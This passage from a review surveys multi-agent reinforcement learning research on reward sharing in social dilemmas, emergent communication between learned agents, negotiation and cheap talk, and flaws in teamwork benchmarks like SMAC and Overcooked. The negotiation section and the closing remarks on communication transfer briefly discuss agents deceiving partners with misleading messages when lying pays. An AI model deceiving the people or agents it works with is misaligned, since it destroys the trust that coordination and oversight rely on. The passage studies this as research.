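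The difference between the two games is less certain than their separate ranges suggest. In Clean Up, the result at s = 0.29 was worse than the best result with a p-value of 0.06, which counted as significant under the researchers' cutoff of 0.1. With the more common cutoff of 0.05, Clean Up would have had the same range as Harvest. When Willis and colleagues trained new groups from agents that had only played alone, the groups also learned to cooperate at values of s slightly above the estimated range, though more slowly. The level is therefore better understood as the amount of sharing that gets a group out of selfish habits than as a strict limit on when cooperation is possible.

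The label "defector" needs some care in Clean Up, because the agents that Willis and colleagues used as defectors also cleaned the river, though they usually waited until it was dirtier. Before any sharing of rewards, three agents in one recorded group cleaned at the start, left once apples appeared and returned when the apples stopped growing. After training with sharing, one of the three cleaned full-time, collected no apples and received only the rewards that the others shared with it.

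### Four agents or five

In Harvest, the number of players mattered as much as the sharing. Selfish agents did well in groups of up to four, but groups of five or more stripped the map of apples. Willis and colleagues give an explanation close to the one the public goods formula would suggest. An agent that takes an apple gets all of its value, but its share of the loss from slower regrowth shrinks as the group grows.

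Crowding is another possible cause, because more agents were eating from the same apple patches. The researchers adjusted the growth of apples and pollution to the number of players in Clean Up, but not in Harvest. Crowding can't be the whole explanation, because seven agents did preserve the apples once they shared enough reward. Even so, they collected less in total than a single agent had on its own.

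A finding that selfish agents sustain a commons could thus hold for four agents but not for five, even with the same map, rewards and learning algorithm.

### When the dilemma isn't one

In Externality Mushrooms, the group's results became slightly worse as agents shared more of their rewards. Willis and colleagues therefore suspected that the game was not a social dilemma, and a Schelling diagram supported this. Their definition requires every additional cooperator to raise the group's total reward, but in Mushrooms the total was highest when one agent defected. Agents were also generally better off cooperating. The "cooperators" and "defectors" in this comparison had all learned entirely from their own rewards, but only the cooperators had trained in groups that grew gradually.

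The design is misleading because eating a mushroom not only gives out points but also affects what grows next. New red mushrooms can appear after any meal, but new green ones appear only after someone eats a green or blue one. Agapiou and colleagues call Mushrooms a social dilemma with immediate feedback, in which everyone feels the effect of an action without delay. This is true of the points, but not of the effect on regrowth. With five players, an agent that eats green instead of red gives up 0.6 points at once. It gets 0.4 points from every later green mushroom that anybody eats, so, ignoring digestion time, two extra green meals by anyone more than make up for the loss.

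In their notes on one test, Agapiou and colleagues warn that an agent among red-eaters will exhaust the supply of mushrooms if it also eats only red ones. They seem not to have considered whether eating green might therefore be in an agent's own interest. Joel Leibo is an author of both their paper and the one that corrects it. Guo and colleagues nevertheless list Mushrooms as a game of Chicken in SocialJax. Both classifications could be right, depending on which policies count as cooperative.

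Selfish agents trained with plain PPO ate almost nothing but red mushrooms, even though eating green was in their own interest. The benefit of eating green arrives many steps later, through what other agents eat, and the algorithm failed to learn this connection. Adding players gradually solved the problem. A green mushroom gives an agent playing alone 2 points, twice as much as a red one. With two players, both colors give the eater the same reward, and in larger groups red gives more immediately. Agents therefore learned to eat green when the reward was immediate and kept doing so as the group grew. Willis and colleagues say that the agents learned to appreciate the long-term benefits, but the agents may simply have kept a habit that happened to remain rewarding.

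The agents trained with plain PPO were missing reward they could have had for themselves. Anyone who had run only plain PPO would probably have reported this as selfish agents failing to cooperate in a social dilemma. An environment can therefore hide cooperation as well as produce it artificially, so a failure to cooperate needs as much checking as a success.

### When the rewards change

Most of the methods described so far have numbers that researchers chose for particular payoffs. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) tested how several such methods perform when the payoffs change, using the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the Coin Game with two and four players, and a twelve-player Harvest. During training, they multiplied all rewards by a factor that grew, shrank or oscillated, and in one case they also added a small constant.

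Inequity aversion did poorly in the prisoner's dilemma even before any change. The payoffs were T = 0, R = −1, P = −2 and S = −3, and the researchers kept the coefficients that Hughes and colleagues had found best in two apple games. In a single round, the guilt term lowers the payoff for exploiting a cooperator from 0 to −0.15, which is still much better than the −1 for mutual cooperation. The guilt coefficient β would have to exceed 1/3, nearly seven times the value used, to remove this incentive to defect. The envy term lowers the exploited player's payoff from −3 to −18, which makes cooperating riskier.

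An older method called MATE fails for a different reason. Its agents reward each other with tokens of fixed value, and in this game a token must be worth at least 1 point to make cooperation worthwhile. Multiplying all the payoffs by 10 raises that minimum to 10. MATE's agents kept their tokens at 1, and they cooperated less under nearly every change, in some cases less than agents with no incentives.

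Altmann and colleagues' own method, DRIVE, sets the incentive from the agents' current rewards. An agent that is doing at least as well as it expected tells its neighbors what it just earned. Each neighbor replies with the difference between its own average reward and that figure, and both use this difference to adjust their rewards. If one player exploits another in the prisoner's dilemma, the adjustment swaps their payoffs, so the exploiter gets S and the victim gets T. This swap happens at any reward scale. DRIVE's agents kept cooperating through all the reward changes, although cooperation dipped briefly when the oscillating factor came close to zero.

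This result shows robustness to a change of units, which could matter if a sensor wears out or prices rise. The changes left greed and fear in place, and the agents kept learning throughout, so the experiment doesn't show that agents that had learned to cooperate would keep doing so in a different game. The swap also turns the prisoner's dilemma into a Harmony Game, so DRIVE's agents face no dilemma as long as everyone reports rewards honestly. The researchers acknowledge that false reports could undermine cooperation.

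### Cooperative programs found by search

A language model can also write a cooperative policy as a program. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Gallego (2026) had one model write Python programs for a ten-player Clean Up and a four-player Gathering. A second model, working as a coding agent, repeatedly rewrote the first one's instructions, feedback and tools, and kept the changes that improved a chosen measure of welfare. In Clean Up, with Gemini 3.1 Pro writing the programs, this raised the group's reward from 1.93 to 3.20 points per step.

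The kind of cooperation that appeared depended on the measure being optimized. When the goal was the highest total reward, the programs typically gave some agents permanent cleaning duty, and the worst-off agent lost 211 points per episode on average. When the goal was to help the worst-off agent, that agent gained 290 points, and the total fell only slightly, to 3.16. In three of the four runs with this goal, the coding agent introduced a rota so that agents took turns cleaning. In the fourth, all agents switched together between cleaning and collecting. The coding agent introduced no fairness mechanism in any of the four runs that aimed for the highest total. A group with a rota and a group with permanent cleaners would therefore look about equally cooperative if judged by total reward alone.

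In Gallego's experiments, a single program controls all the agents and sees the entire map, so no agent decides whether cooperating is in its own interest. He calls the result "a joint-optimization outcome, not an equilibrium under individual rationality". In an equilibrium, no agent could gain by abandoning its cleaning shift while the others kept to theirs. The experiments do not test whether this holds, and Gallego leaves groups whose members run different programs for future work.

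## Learned communication between agents

In most of the games discussed so far, agents could inform one another only through their actions. Researchers have also given agents a separate channel for messages, and the agents often learn to use it. Papers on the subject call the result an emergent language, but the design of the game can determine much of the language's form before any agent starts learning.

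### A speaker, a listener and a channel

The philosopher David Lewis described the basic signalling game in 1969. A speaker sees the state of the world, for example which of four pictures is the target, and sends one symbol from a fixed set. A listener sees the symbol but not the state, and chooses an action. If the action fits the state, both players get the same reward. The symbols have no meaning at the start. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk, because sending one doesn't reduce the reward or commit either player to anything.

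In these games, one agent has all the information and only the other can act, so they can earn a reliable reward only by using the communication channel. Because they share the reward, neither has a reason to lie. A pair that does much better than guessing must therefore be communicating. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) make this point in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, writing that success in such games depends "trivially" on having a code.

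Success also depends on the number of symbols. With four states and four symbols, a pair can learn to succeed every time. With only two symbols, the speaker has to use the same symbol for more than one state, and if the states are equally common, even the best pair succeeds only half the time.

The rules don't determine which symbol goes with which state. There are 24 ways to match four symbols to four states, all equally good, and each training run settles on one more or less by chance. If a speaker is paired with a listener from another run, whose code is unrelated to its own, the listener will on average decode one symbol in four correctly, which is no better than guessing.

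### Signalling without listening

It is harder to tell whether a channel matters when agents have other ways to earn reward. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, divided communication into two parts:

- Positive signalling means that an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does.
- Positive listening means that at least one message changes the receiver's behavior, compared with receiving no message.

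Most of the measures they reviewed tested only for signalling, which can occur without any listening.

For example, in half the rounds of a game, two agents each earn a point if both go left. In the other half, they each earn a point if both go right. Both agents can see which kind of round it is. One agent, the speaker, sends A when it is about to go left and B when it is about to go right. The last column of the table shows what the other agent, the listener, does if a researcher secretly swaps the message.

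| Round | Message | Speaker goes | Listener goes | Listener goes after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left pays | A | Left | Left | Left |
| Right pays | B | Right | Right | Right |

The message predicts the speaker's action perfectly. Mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, puts a number on this. Each of the two pairings of message and action has a probability of 1/2, but would have a probability of 1/4 if messages and actions were unrelated. The mutual information is therefore

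½ log₂(½ ÷ ¼) + ½ log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 1 bit,

the maximum for two actions. Yet the listener looks only at the kind of round, and the pair would earn just as much without a channel.

The message also matches the listener's action every time, because both depend on the kind of round. This example suggests that a correlation between one agent's messages and the other's actions is not sufficient evidence of listening, at least when both agents can see the same thing, although Lowe and colleagues list it as sufficient. The swap reveals that the listener ignores the messages. If the designer hid the kind of round from the listener, the same messages would become essential, and the pair would lose every point if they were all swapped.

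Lowe and colleagues found that agents can learn on their own to signal without listening to each other. In the matrix communication games they studied, two agents with partly overlapping interests see a table of payoffs, exchange messages and then act at the same time. When the table stayed the same in every round, as in a prisoner's dilemma, the agents never learned to signal. When the researchers drew a new table at random each round, the agents' messages began to predict their actions. But changing a message had almost no effect on the other agent's choice in 89% of games with two actions per player, and in 99.9% of games with eight.

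The researchers then trained new agents on a scrambled channel, where each agent received a random symbol instead of the one its partner sent, so no message could help any agent. The table shows the mutual information between an agent's messages and its own next action, which was 0.016 or less for agents that sent random messages.

| Training condition | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
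| Normal channel | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Scrambled channel | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate network for messages | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Scrambling the messages made no clear difference, so the agents can't have learned to signal because it was useful. The last two rows suggest that the signalling arose because each agent normally used one neural network for both actions and messages. To act well, the network has to sort situations by the action they call for, and a message output attached to the same layers picks up some of that sorting even without training. With a separate network for messages, most of the signalling disappeared. The listeners also had little reason to use the messages, because they could predict their partner's move about as well from the payoff table alone.

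Lowe and colleagues don't say that this failure is common. They advise changing messages and observing the effect. They warn against the simpler test of switching off a trained agent's channel, since a neural network may perform worse on an unfamiliar input even if the messages contained nothing useful. It is better to train one set of agents with a channel and another without, and compare them.

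Researchers can also design training to encourage agents both to send useful messages and to respond to them. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) added one training term that favors informative messages and another that favors reacting to them, and agents then learned useful codes more consistently. When the researchers overrode the messages, the listener reached its goal significantly faster, which confirmed that it was responding to them. They tested only games with a shared reward, and they note that in other games, sending informative messages and reacting to messages could both make an agent easier to exploit.

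### Serial numbers and noise

By 2017, several papers had reported that agents in such games invent languages that people can interpret. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, tested what conditions this requires. Their game has 64 objects, each with one of four colors, four styles and four shapes. An answerer sees an object, and a questioner who can't see it has to report two of its attributes, such as color and shape. Only the questioner knows which two. Each agent sends one symbol per round for two rounds, and then the questioner guesses.

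Kottur and colleagues trained pairs on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest, under three sets of limits.

| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer has a memory | Success on familiar objects | Success on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 100% | 74.4% |

With 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave each object something like a serial number, so the code could not describe an object that had no number. With 12 symbols, it took the question into account, but the meaning of its second symbol depended on its first. The agents developed a compositional code, in which symbols have stable meanings that combine, only under the tightest limits. One question symbol stood for color, another for shape, and each answer named a value.

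The number of possible messages helps to explain why. Two answers drawn from 64 symbols make 4,096 combinations, far more than the 64 objects need, while four symbols allow only 16, exactly the number of value pairs that the questioner may have to tell apart. An answerer without a memory also can't give a symbol one meaning in the first round and another in the second. These limits leave few alternatives to using words for attributes. The last step changed both the vocabulary and the memory, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. The test also covered only about 13 objects.

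After Kottur and colleagues studied how agents used their symbols, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, studied what the symbols meant. They repeated a well-known game in which the speaker and listener see the same two photographs of different things, such as a beaver and a bayonet, and the speaker has to indicate one of them. In a harder version, the two agents see different photographs of the same two things, which should encourage them to use a symbol for "beaver" rather than for details of one picture.

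The researchers then gave the trained agents pairs of inputs made of random numbers instead of image data. Agents from the original game succeeded on 95% of these noise pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Agents from the harder version succeeded on 87%, slightly more than their 83% on the photographs they had trained for. Noise depicts no objects, so the agents must have been comparing low-level features of the two inputs. In more than 99% of noise pairs, the speaker's preferred symbol changed when the researchers made the other input the target, so its symbols seem to have expressed a difference between two inputs rather than a kind of object.

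The agents' code carried over to new inputs because it had so little to do with what the pictures showed, which counts against treating transfer as a sign of understanding. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) argues that this result is unsurprising, since a code based on fine visual detail is an easy way to win the game.

### What such games can show about the origin of language

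Signalling games are still a reasonable way to study how language could begin, despite these results. Lewis wanted to explain how signals could acquire meaning among creatures that have no language in which to agree on one. One working example is enough to show that this is possible, and a simple example is better than a rich one because its setup has fewer parts that could supply the meanings in advance.

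Control also lets researchers add one pressure at a time. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) points out that experiments with people, statistical models and neural networks all use the same kind of game, so their results can be compared. One mismatch is that people use shorter expressions for things they mention often, whereas neural speakers tend to use all the length available, because longer messages are easier for a listener to tell apart. Speaking takes effort for people but not for these agents, so effort is a plausible explanation for why common words are short. One can read Kottur and colleagues' result in the same way, since people have limited memory too, even if the limit looks arbitrary for a computer program.

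In experiments like this, the designer's influence is what is being tested. A fair summary of the work by Kottur and colleagues is "agents with few symbols and no memory invent reusable words", which is more accurate and more interesting to a linguist than "agents invent language".

### Negotiators with a reason to lie

The players in these games want the same thing. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) gave agents conflicting interests. Two agents divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, and each knows only its own values for them. They take turns proposing a split until one accepts the other's latest proposal. If time runs out first, both get nothing.

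The experiments tested two communication channels and two kinds of reward. One channel shows the other agent the proposal itself, which is binding, and the other carries strings of arbitrary symbols, which are cheap talk. Selfish agents get the value of their own items, while prosocial agents get the sum of both agents' values. The table shows the pair's combined reward as a fraction of the best possible.

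| Agents | No channel | Cheap talk only | Both channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Prosocial | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

Selfish agents bargained reasonably well when they could see proposals, but they made no use of cheap talk and mostly repeated a single symbol. Prosocial agents did use cheap talk, with one agent becoming the speaker and the other the listener. From their messages and the item pool, a separate classifier could recover 81% of the second agent's private values but only 26% of the first agent's, compared with about 20% by guessing. But prosocial agents had little to gain from talking, since they already reached 0.95 without it.

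Cao and colleagues took this as a sign that "cooperation is necessary for language to emerge". That is a broad conclusion to draw from a game that gave selfish agents hardly any reason to believe each other. When cheap talk was the only channel, an agent had to accept or refuse a proposal it couldn't see. Its partner could hint at an even split while secretly claiming everything, and the agents had no memory of earlier games, so they couldn't respond to past deception. Cao and colleagues acknowledge the lack of memory themselves, and suspect that repeated play would make talk more credible by allowing punishment.

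Noukhovitch and colleagues (2021) replied in *Emergent Communication under Competition*. They varied how much the interests of a speaker and a listener overlap, and found that ordinary learning algorithms produce communication between partly competing agents, in proportion to the overlap. They also found that competitive agents could communicate in a slightly modified version of the negotiation game. The selfish agents' failure to communicate may therefore depend on details of the original game.

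Few researchers have followed this up. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey of the field, found only one study in which agents compete for rewards without any common goal.

### Codes that strangers can't read

If each training run produces its own code, agents from different runs should fail to understand each other. Chauhan and Bera (2026) measured this effect in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*. In one task, a drone sees which of four sectors contains a goal and sends one of four symbols to a ground vehicle, which has to drive there. They trained 25 pairs, then matched each drone with the vehicles from all the other pairs. The success rate was 0.980 for original pairs and 0.144 for mismatched ones. A scripted vehicle that received no messages succeeded at a rate of 0.242, so messages from another pair's drone seem to have been worse than none.

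Chauhan and Bera tried to translate between the agents' codes with a dictionary that matched symbols in one code to symbols in the other, such as 1 to 3. The best dictionary they could construct left at least 77% of the gap in place, so the codes differed in more than their labels.

Two agents that always succeed together may not share a code in the ordinary sense. *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that take turns as speaker and listener, where the speaker never sees what the listener does and learns only whether both got the reward. The table shows a simple case of the kind of misunderstanding the paper describes, in which a red light calls for going left and a blue light for going right.

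| | Red light | Blue light |
|---|---|---|
| A speaks to B | A sends x, B goes left | A sends y, B goes right |
| B speaks to A | B sends y, A goes left | B sends x, A goes right |

The pair never makes a mistake, even though x means red when A sends it and blue when B sends it. A third agent that hears from both and can't tell who is speaking will fail B if it goes left on x and fail A if it goes right. The same reasoning shows that three agents who all communicate successfully with one another must share one code. Kondylidis and colleagues reached this result by simulation, finding that at least three agents, all in contact with each other, were enough to guarantee shared meanings. Pairs that had settled into a misunderstanding couldn't establish successful communication with a newcomer, even with thousands more rounds of practice.

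Agents in one group can learn a shared code that another group can't read. *Drawing with Strangers* (Kim, June 2026) made progress on this problem by having agents communicate through drawings. The speaker sees a picture and draws 20 straight strokes, and the listener picks the matching picture out of ten. Kim trained 16 separate groups for each group size, then tested speakers from one group with listeners from another.

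| Pictures | Agents per group | Success within a group | Success between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1 | 0.95 | 0.229 |
| Handwritten digits | 256 | 0.95 | 0.898 |
| Small photographs | 1 | 0.60 | 0.157 |
| Small photographs | 64 | 0.60 | 0.460 |

Guessing would score 0.1. Kim's explanation is that an agent with many partners can't learn each one's quirks, so it relies on what they all share, which is how the picture looks. The drawings did come to resemble the pictures more as groups grew, although people still find them hard to recognize. Understanding between groups improved much more slowly when a single speaker had many listeners, or a single listener had many speakers, than when agents had many partners in both roles.

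The same remedy may not work for arbitrary symbols, which, unlike drawings, don't resemble what they stand for. Kim notes that earlier research on symbolic codes found diminishing returns from larger groups. The strangers in this experiment also differed little from an agent's usual partners, since every group had the same network design, pictures and size.

Other work tries to make agents understandable to strangers by discouraging private codes. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) randomizes the channel during training. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, encourage agents to look at the same objects, which improved coordination with unknown partners. Private conventions cause similar problems in team games without a communication channel. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025)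 avoids invented codes by testing agents that talk in ordinary language.

### The same channel in other surroundings

A communication channel can become useless in a new environment even if the partner stays the same. Chauhan and Bera compared three tasks in which one agent knows something the other needs, with four symbols allowed in each. They compared agents trained to invent a code with agents that received scripted messages. The table shows success rates.

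| Task | No messages | Learned messages | Scripted messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drone directs a ground vehicle | 0.000 | 0.983 | 0.999 |
| Two arms move a bar, and one arm can't see the target or the bar | 0.494 | 0.562 | 0.936 |
| Two humanoids carry a load by fixed handles | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The humanoids don't need messages, because each can feel through the load where the other is going. Chauhan and Bera point out that earlier work on communication in simulated bodies mostly split a single robot body between several agents, the kind of setting where messages add nothing. Messages became valuable to the two arms because the researchers hid the bar from the blind arm, which could otherwise have told from the bar's movement where its partner was steering.

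The learned code did not measurably help the arms, although the scripted messages show that four symbols were enough. When Chauhan and Bera started training with a listener that already understood the scripted messages, success with learned messages rose to 0.857. So agents can use a good code in this task but rarely find one on their own. A different learning method did somewhat better than the original, reaching 0.691, so the failure is partly due to the algorithm.

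Agents' messages can also remain informative in a new setting without helping them choose the right action. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), agents had to combine a partner's hidden state with a context number to choose one of three actions. In contexts the agents had never met, messages still carried information about the sender, and a classifier could still read the partner's state perfectly from the listener's internal activity. But the listener chose the right action 32.9% of the time with messages and 33.3% without, no better than guessing. The paper explains that each context had its own input to the network, so a new context activated an input that had never been used in training. Testing only whether messages carried information, or whether that information reached the listener, would have missed this failure.

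Tests on new tasks are usually less demanding. *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication* (2025) freezes a trained speaker and trains new listeners to do other things with its messages, such as classifying or reconstructing the image. Success would show that the messages contain more than the original game required, but not that an existing listener could cope with a new task. How much a code contains also depends on the game. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (Levy, Paradise and colleagues, 2025) found that codes were easier to translate into human language when agents had learned them on more semantically varied tasks.

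Codes of arbitrary symbols mostly fail between agents that did not train together, unless something in training prevents private conventions. Drawings can carry over well between large groups of agents trained on the same pictures. There is less evidence about new tasks and environments, and it is less encouraging. The larger gap for safety is that the speaker and listener shared a goal in all of these transfer experiments. The experiments test whether an unfamiliar listener can understand a message, but not whether the speaker would stay honest if it could gain by lying.

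## Teamwork benchmarks and unfamiliar partners

In many multi-agent games, all the players share one reward, so an agent can't gain at a teammate's expense, and selfishness can't explain a team's poor results. Researchers use these games as benchmarks for coordination skill. A high score is weaker evidence of that skill if agents can earn it without watching each other, or if they can earn it only with the partners they trained with. Popular benchmarks have turned out to have both problems.

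### Winning battles without looking

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a set of 14 battle scenarios in the video game StarCraft II. Each learning agent controls one unit, sees only what is near that unit and can't send messages. The game's built-in AI controls the enemy units. Some scenarios call for a particular tactic, such as blocking a narrow corridor so that six units can hold off 24 attackers. Hundreds of papers cite the benchmark, and by 2022 the best methods won almost every battle in most scenarios.

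Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, tested how much the agents needed to see. They trained "blind" policies that received only the agent's identity and the time step, so an agent could learn what to do at each step but couldn't react to anything. On several maps, these policies won as often as policies that received observations. On others they won less often but still did well. At least one of the two standard learning algorithms they tried produced a good blind policy on all but four maps.

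Policies that cannot see the battle can still win because the same units start in the same places every time, so the battles hardly vary. If nothing in a game is random, some fixed sequence of moves is as good as any strategy. Finding that sequence can still be difficult, since a team may have to discover that it should concentrate its fire on one enemy at a time. The training algorithm also had access to the full state of the battle, although the policies it produced did not. A win therefore shows that the agents found a joint plan, but not that they could adjust it if an enemy appeared somewhere else.

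The revised benchmark, SMACv2, makes three changes:

- It draws the types of unit on each team at random before every battle.
- It also randomizes the starting positions. In some battles the two teams mirror each other, and in others the enemy surrounds the agents' team.
- It gives each type of unit its true sight range and, with a minimum of 2, its true attack range. In the original, these were the same for every type.

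Policies without observations failed on every revised map. Policies with observations also did worse on these maps than on the originals, and they rarely won when the enemy had extra units.

Ellis and colleagues added an optional challenge in which teammates know different things. In its hardest setting, only the first agent to spot an enemy can ever see it. Teams came close to solving some of these battles when everyone could see the enemies, but did poorly when only the first agent could. The original maps rarely tested this, because an agent could see for itself most of what it needed.

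### A convention that needs no eyes

*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game that seems impossible to play well without watching the other players. At every step, each of four agents picks an action and predicts what the other three will pick. Each agent sees only what its two neighbors did one step earlier. The team's reward is the accuracy of the predictions.

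Agents can easily get around the problem by always picking the same action, since each can then predict the others without observing them. Agents trained with and without memory, and with and without observations, did almost perfectly in all four combinations. Those that received observations made little use of them.

They then replaced two of the four agents with scripted partners. Each scripted partner repeats one action for a few steps before moving on to the next, for example 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, and starts each episode at a random point in its cycle. Anyone who watches it for a while can predict its actions.

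| Agents | Score with training partners | Score with two scripted partners |
|---|---|---|
| Observations and memory | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Observations, no memory | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Memory, no observations | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Neither | 9.23 | 4.62 |

Scores fell by about half, and agents that could see did no better than blind ones. With four possible actions, an agent that still predicts its old partner perfectly but guesses at random about the two newcomers would be right half the time. The scores are therefore roughly what they would be if the agents learned nothing from watching their new partners.

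In the last experiment, Tessera and colleagues trained new agents alongside the scripted partners from the start. Agents with observations and memory now learned to work out where a partner was in its cycle and what it would do next. Agents without memory did worse, and blind agents failed. The networks and learning algorithm had not changed, so the earlier failure was not due to a lack of ability.

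The researchers conclude that the benchmark is at fault when agents succeed through an arbitrary convention. In their own game, though, the rules stayed the same and only the co-players changed, so a designer could fix the problem by choosing different training partners instead of inventing a new game. The experiment does not show whether the successful agents could predict a partner that follows some other kind of pattern.

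The same work found a similar weakness in MABrax, a benchmark in which separate agents control the body parts of a simulated robot. In some of its tasks, agents that observed nothing, not even the time step, still earned a fair amount of reward.

### Six measures, 37 tasks

A year later, in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) proposed six measures of what a benchmark requires. They applied these measures to agents with and without memory, trained on 37 tasks using two common algorithms. The first measure compares scores, and the other five use mutual information.

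- The memory gap is the score of agents with memory minus the score of agents without it.
- History relevance is how much an agent's past reveals about its next action, beyond what its current observation reveals.
- Observation relevance is how much the current observation reveals about that action.
- Private information flow is how much one agent's past and current observation reveal about a teammate's action, beyond what the teammate's own past and observation reveal.
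- Action coupling is how much two agents' simultaneous actions reveal about each other, beyond what their current observations explain. It would be high for two agents that see nothing useful but always go opposite ways.
- Directed information is how much one agent's past reveals about a teammate's later action, beyond what the teammate's own past reveals. It was high in a task where one agent sees the goal and has to guide another there with messages.

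The researchers turned these measures into four tests. A task passes the memory test if memory significantly raises the score and the agents' actions depend on their history. The other three tests measure private information flow, action coupling and directed information, and a task passes each one if that measure is higher than in a version of the data with the actions shuffled. These three tests are lenient, since one agent under one training method is enough for a pass.

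| Group of tasks | Tasks | Memory helps | Private information flow | Action coupling | Directed information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE (moving particles) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, original StarCraft maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, revised StarCraft maps | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MABrax (robot bodies) | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi (a card game) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked (a kitchen game) | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
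| Overcooked V2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Total | 37 | 16 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

MPE is the only group in which every task passed all four tests. Based on the lowest number in each row, at most eight of the 37 tasks could have passed all four. Agents' actions depended on their history in all 37 tasks, but memory improved the score in only 16. In the other 21, agents seem to have tracked information they didn't need.

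These results depend on the trained agents as well as the tasks. Hanabi players see everyone's cards except their own and have to work out what a teammate meant by a hint, so memory ought to help. Tessera and colleagues suggest that the two algorithms failed to use it well. A task can also pass the memory test without requiring agents to remember what they saw. Memory helped on all nine of the original StarCraft maps, but an agent with memory can count time steps, and on many of those maps a policy that knows only the time step can win.

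Private information flow is harder to interpret. Let τ stand for an agent's past, o for its current observation and a for its action. The flow from agent i to agent j is

I(τᵢ, oᵢ ; aⱼ | τⱼ, oⱼ),

which is the information that the first two quantities give about aⱼ once τⱼ and oⱼ are known. But the agents act separately, so agent j can base its action only on τⱼ and oⱼ, plus chance. If both were known in full, agent i's information could add nothing, and the exact value would be zero in every task. The researchers have to approximate an agent's past and estimate the flow from limited data, so the positive values may come from the approximation. The measure does seem to pick up something real, because it was positive in one of five original Overcooked kitchens and in nine of 11 in Overcooked V2, whose designers deliberately hid information from teammates. Still, the 26 passes are less convincing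 than the 16 for memory.

Private information flow appeared in two thirds of both the old and the revised StarCraft maps. Tessera and colleagues take this as a sign that the redesign may not have made teammates' knowledge more important. This criticism is also open to doubt, because the comparison included only three revised maps.

None of the six measures tests what happens when an agent gets a new teammate. An agent that relies on fixed habits may even look robust in other ways. Adding noise to agents' observations in two MPE tasks lowered scores less in the task where the agents' actions depended less on what they saw.

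### Strangers in the kitchen

Researchers test agents with new teammates through cross-play, which pairs agents that did not train together. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) notes that even agents trained with the same algorithm may fail to cooperate if their training runs started from different random seeds. The most common game for these tests is Overcooked, which Carroll, Shah and colleagues adapted from a commercial video game in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two cooks sharing a small kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Both get 20 points for each soup.

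Carroll and colleagues trained a separate agent for each of five kitchens by self-play, in which an agent learns by playing with copies of itself. To simulate a human partner, they recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and trained a network to imitate the players. Self-play agents scored very well with each other and far worse with the simulated person. Part of the drop occurred because the simulated person was a weaker player. But an agent that had trained with that same partner scored much higher with it, so the self-play agents' habits also contributed.

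The self-play agents often had rigid habits. In one kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one. When a human partner was filling the bottom pot, an agent would wait for them to deliver soup from the top one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents relied on everyone walking in one direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

Sixty people then played with the agents. Agents trained with a model that imitated human play scored higher than self-play agents in three kitchens and about the same as the best self-play agents in the other two. The differences were smaller than in simulation, and the researchers suspect this was because people learned to work around the agents' habits. If so, a good score with a person can partly reflect that person's ability to adapt.

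This failure may have been surprising because self-play had produced excellent players of competitive games such as Go. But an opponent's unexpected mistake helps the agent in a competitive game, while a partner's unexpected move in a team game hurts them both.

Carroll and colleagues also proposed training a single agent on arbitrary kitchens, which they had not tried. The agent would meet many more situations and might have to learn more general ways of coordinating, even through self-play.

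### One pair, many kitchens

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, tested whether training agents on varied layouts helps them cooperate with unfamiliar partners. They first used a simple game in which two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and earn points by standing on two different goal squares. If the squares never move, a pair can learn that one agent always goes up and the other always goes down. Two agents from different pairs may then both go up. To prevent this, Jha and colleagues trained agents on randomly placed starting points and goals, where no fixed direction always works. These agents scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners on a layout they had never seen, compared with 0.955 for perfect play.

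The main experiment used Overcooked:

1. The researchers wrote a program that generates kitchens. It takes the walls of one of the five classic kitchens, places the onions, pots, plates and serving counters at random, and rotates the result. It can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ kitchens, all of them solvable.
2. They trained agents by self-play on these kitchens for 3 billion steps, leaving out the five classic ones.
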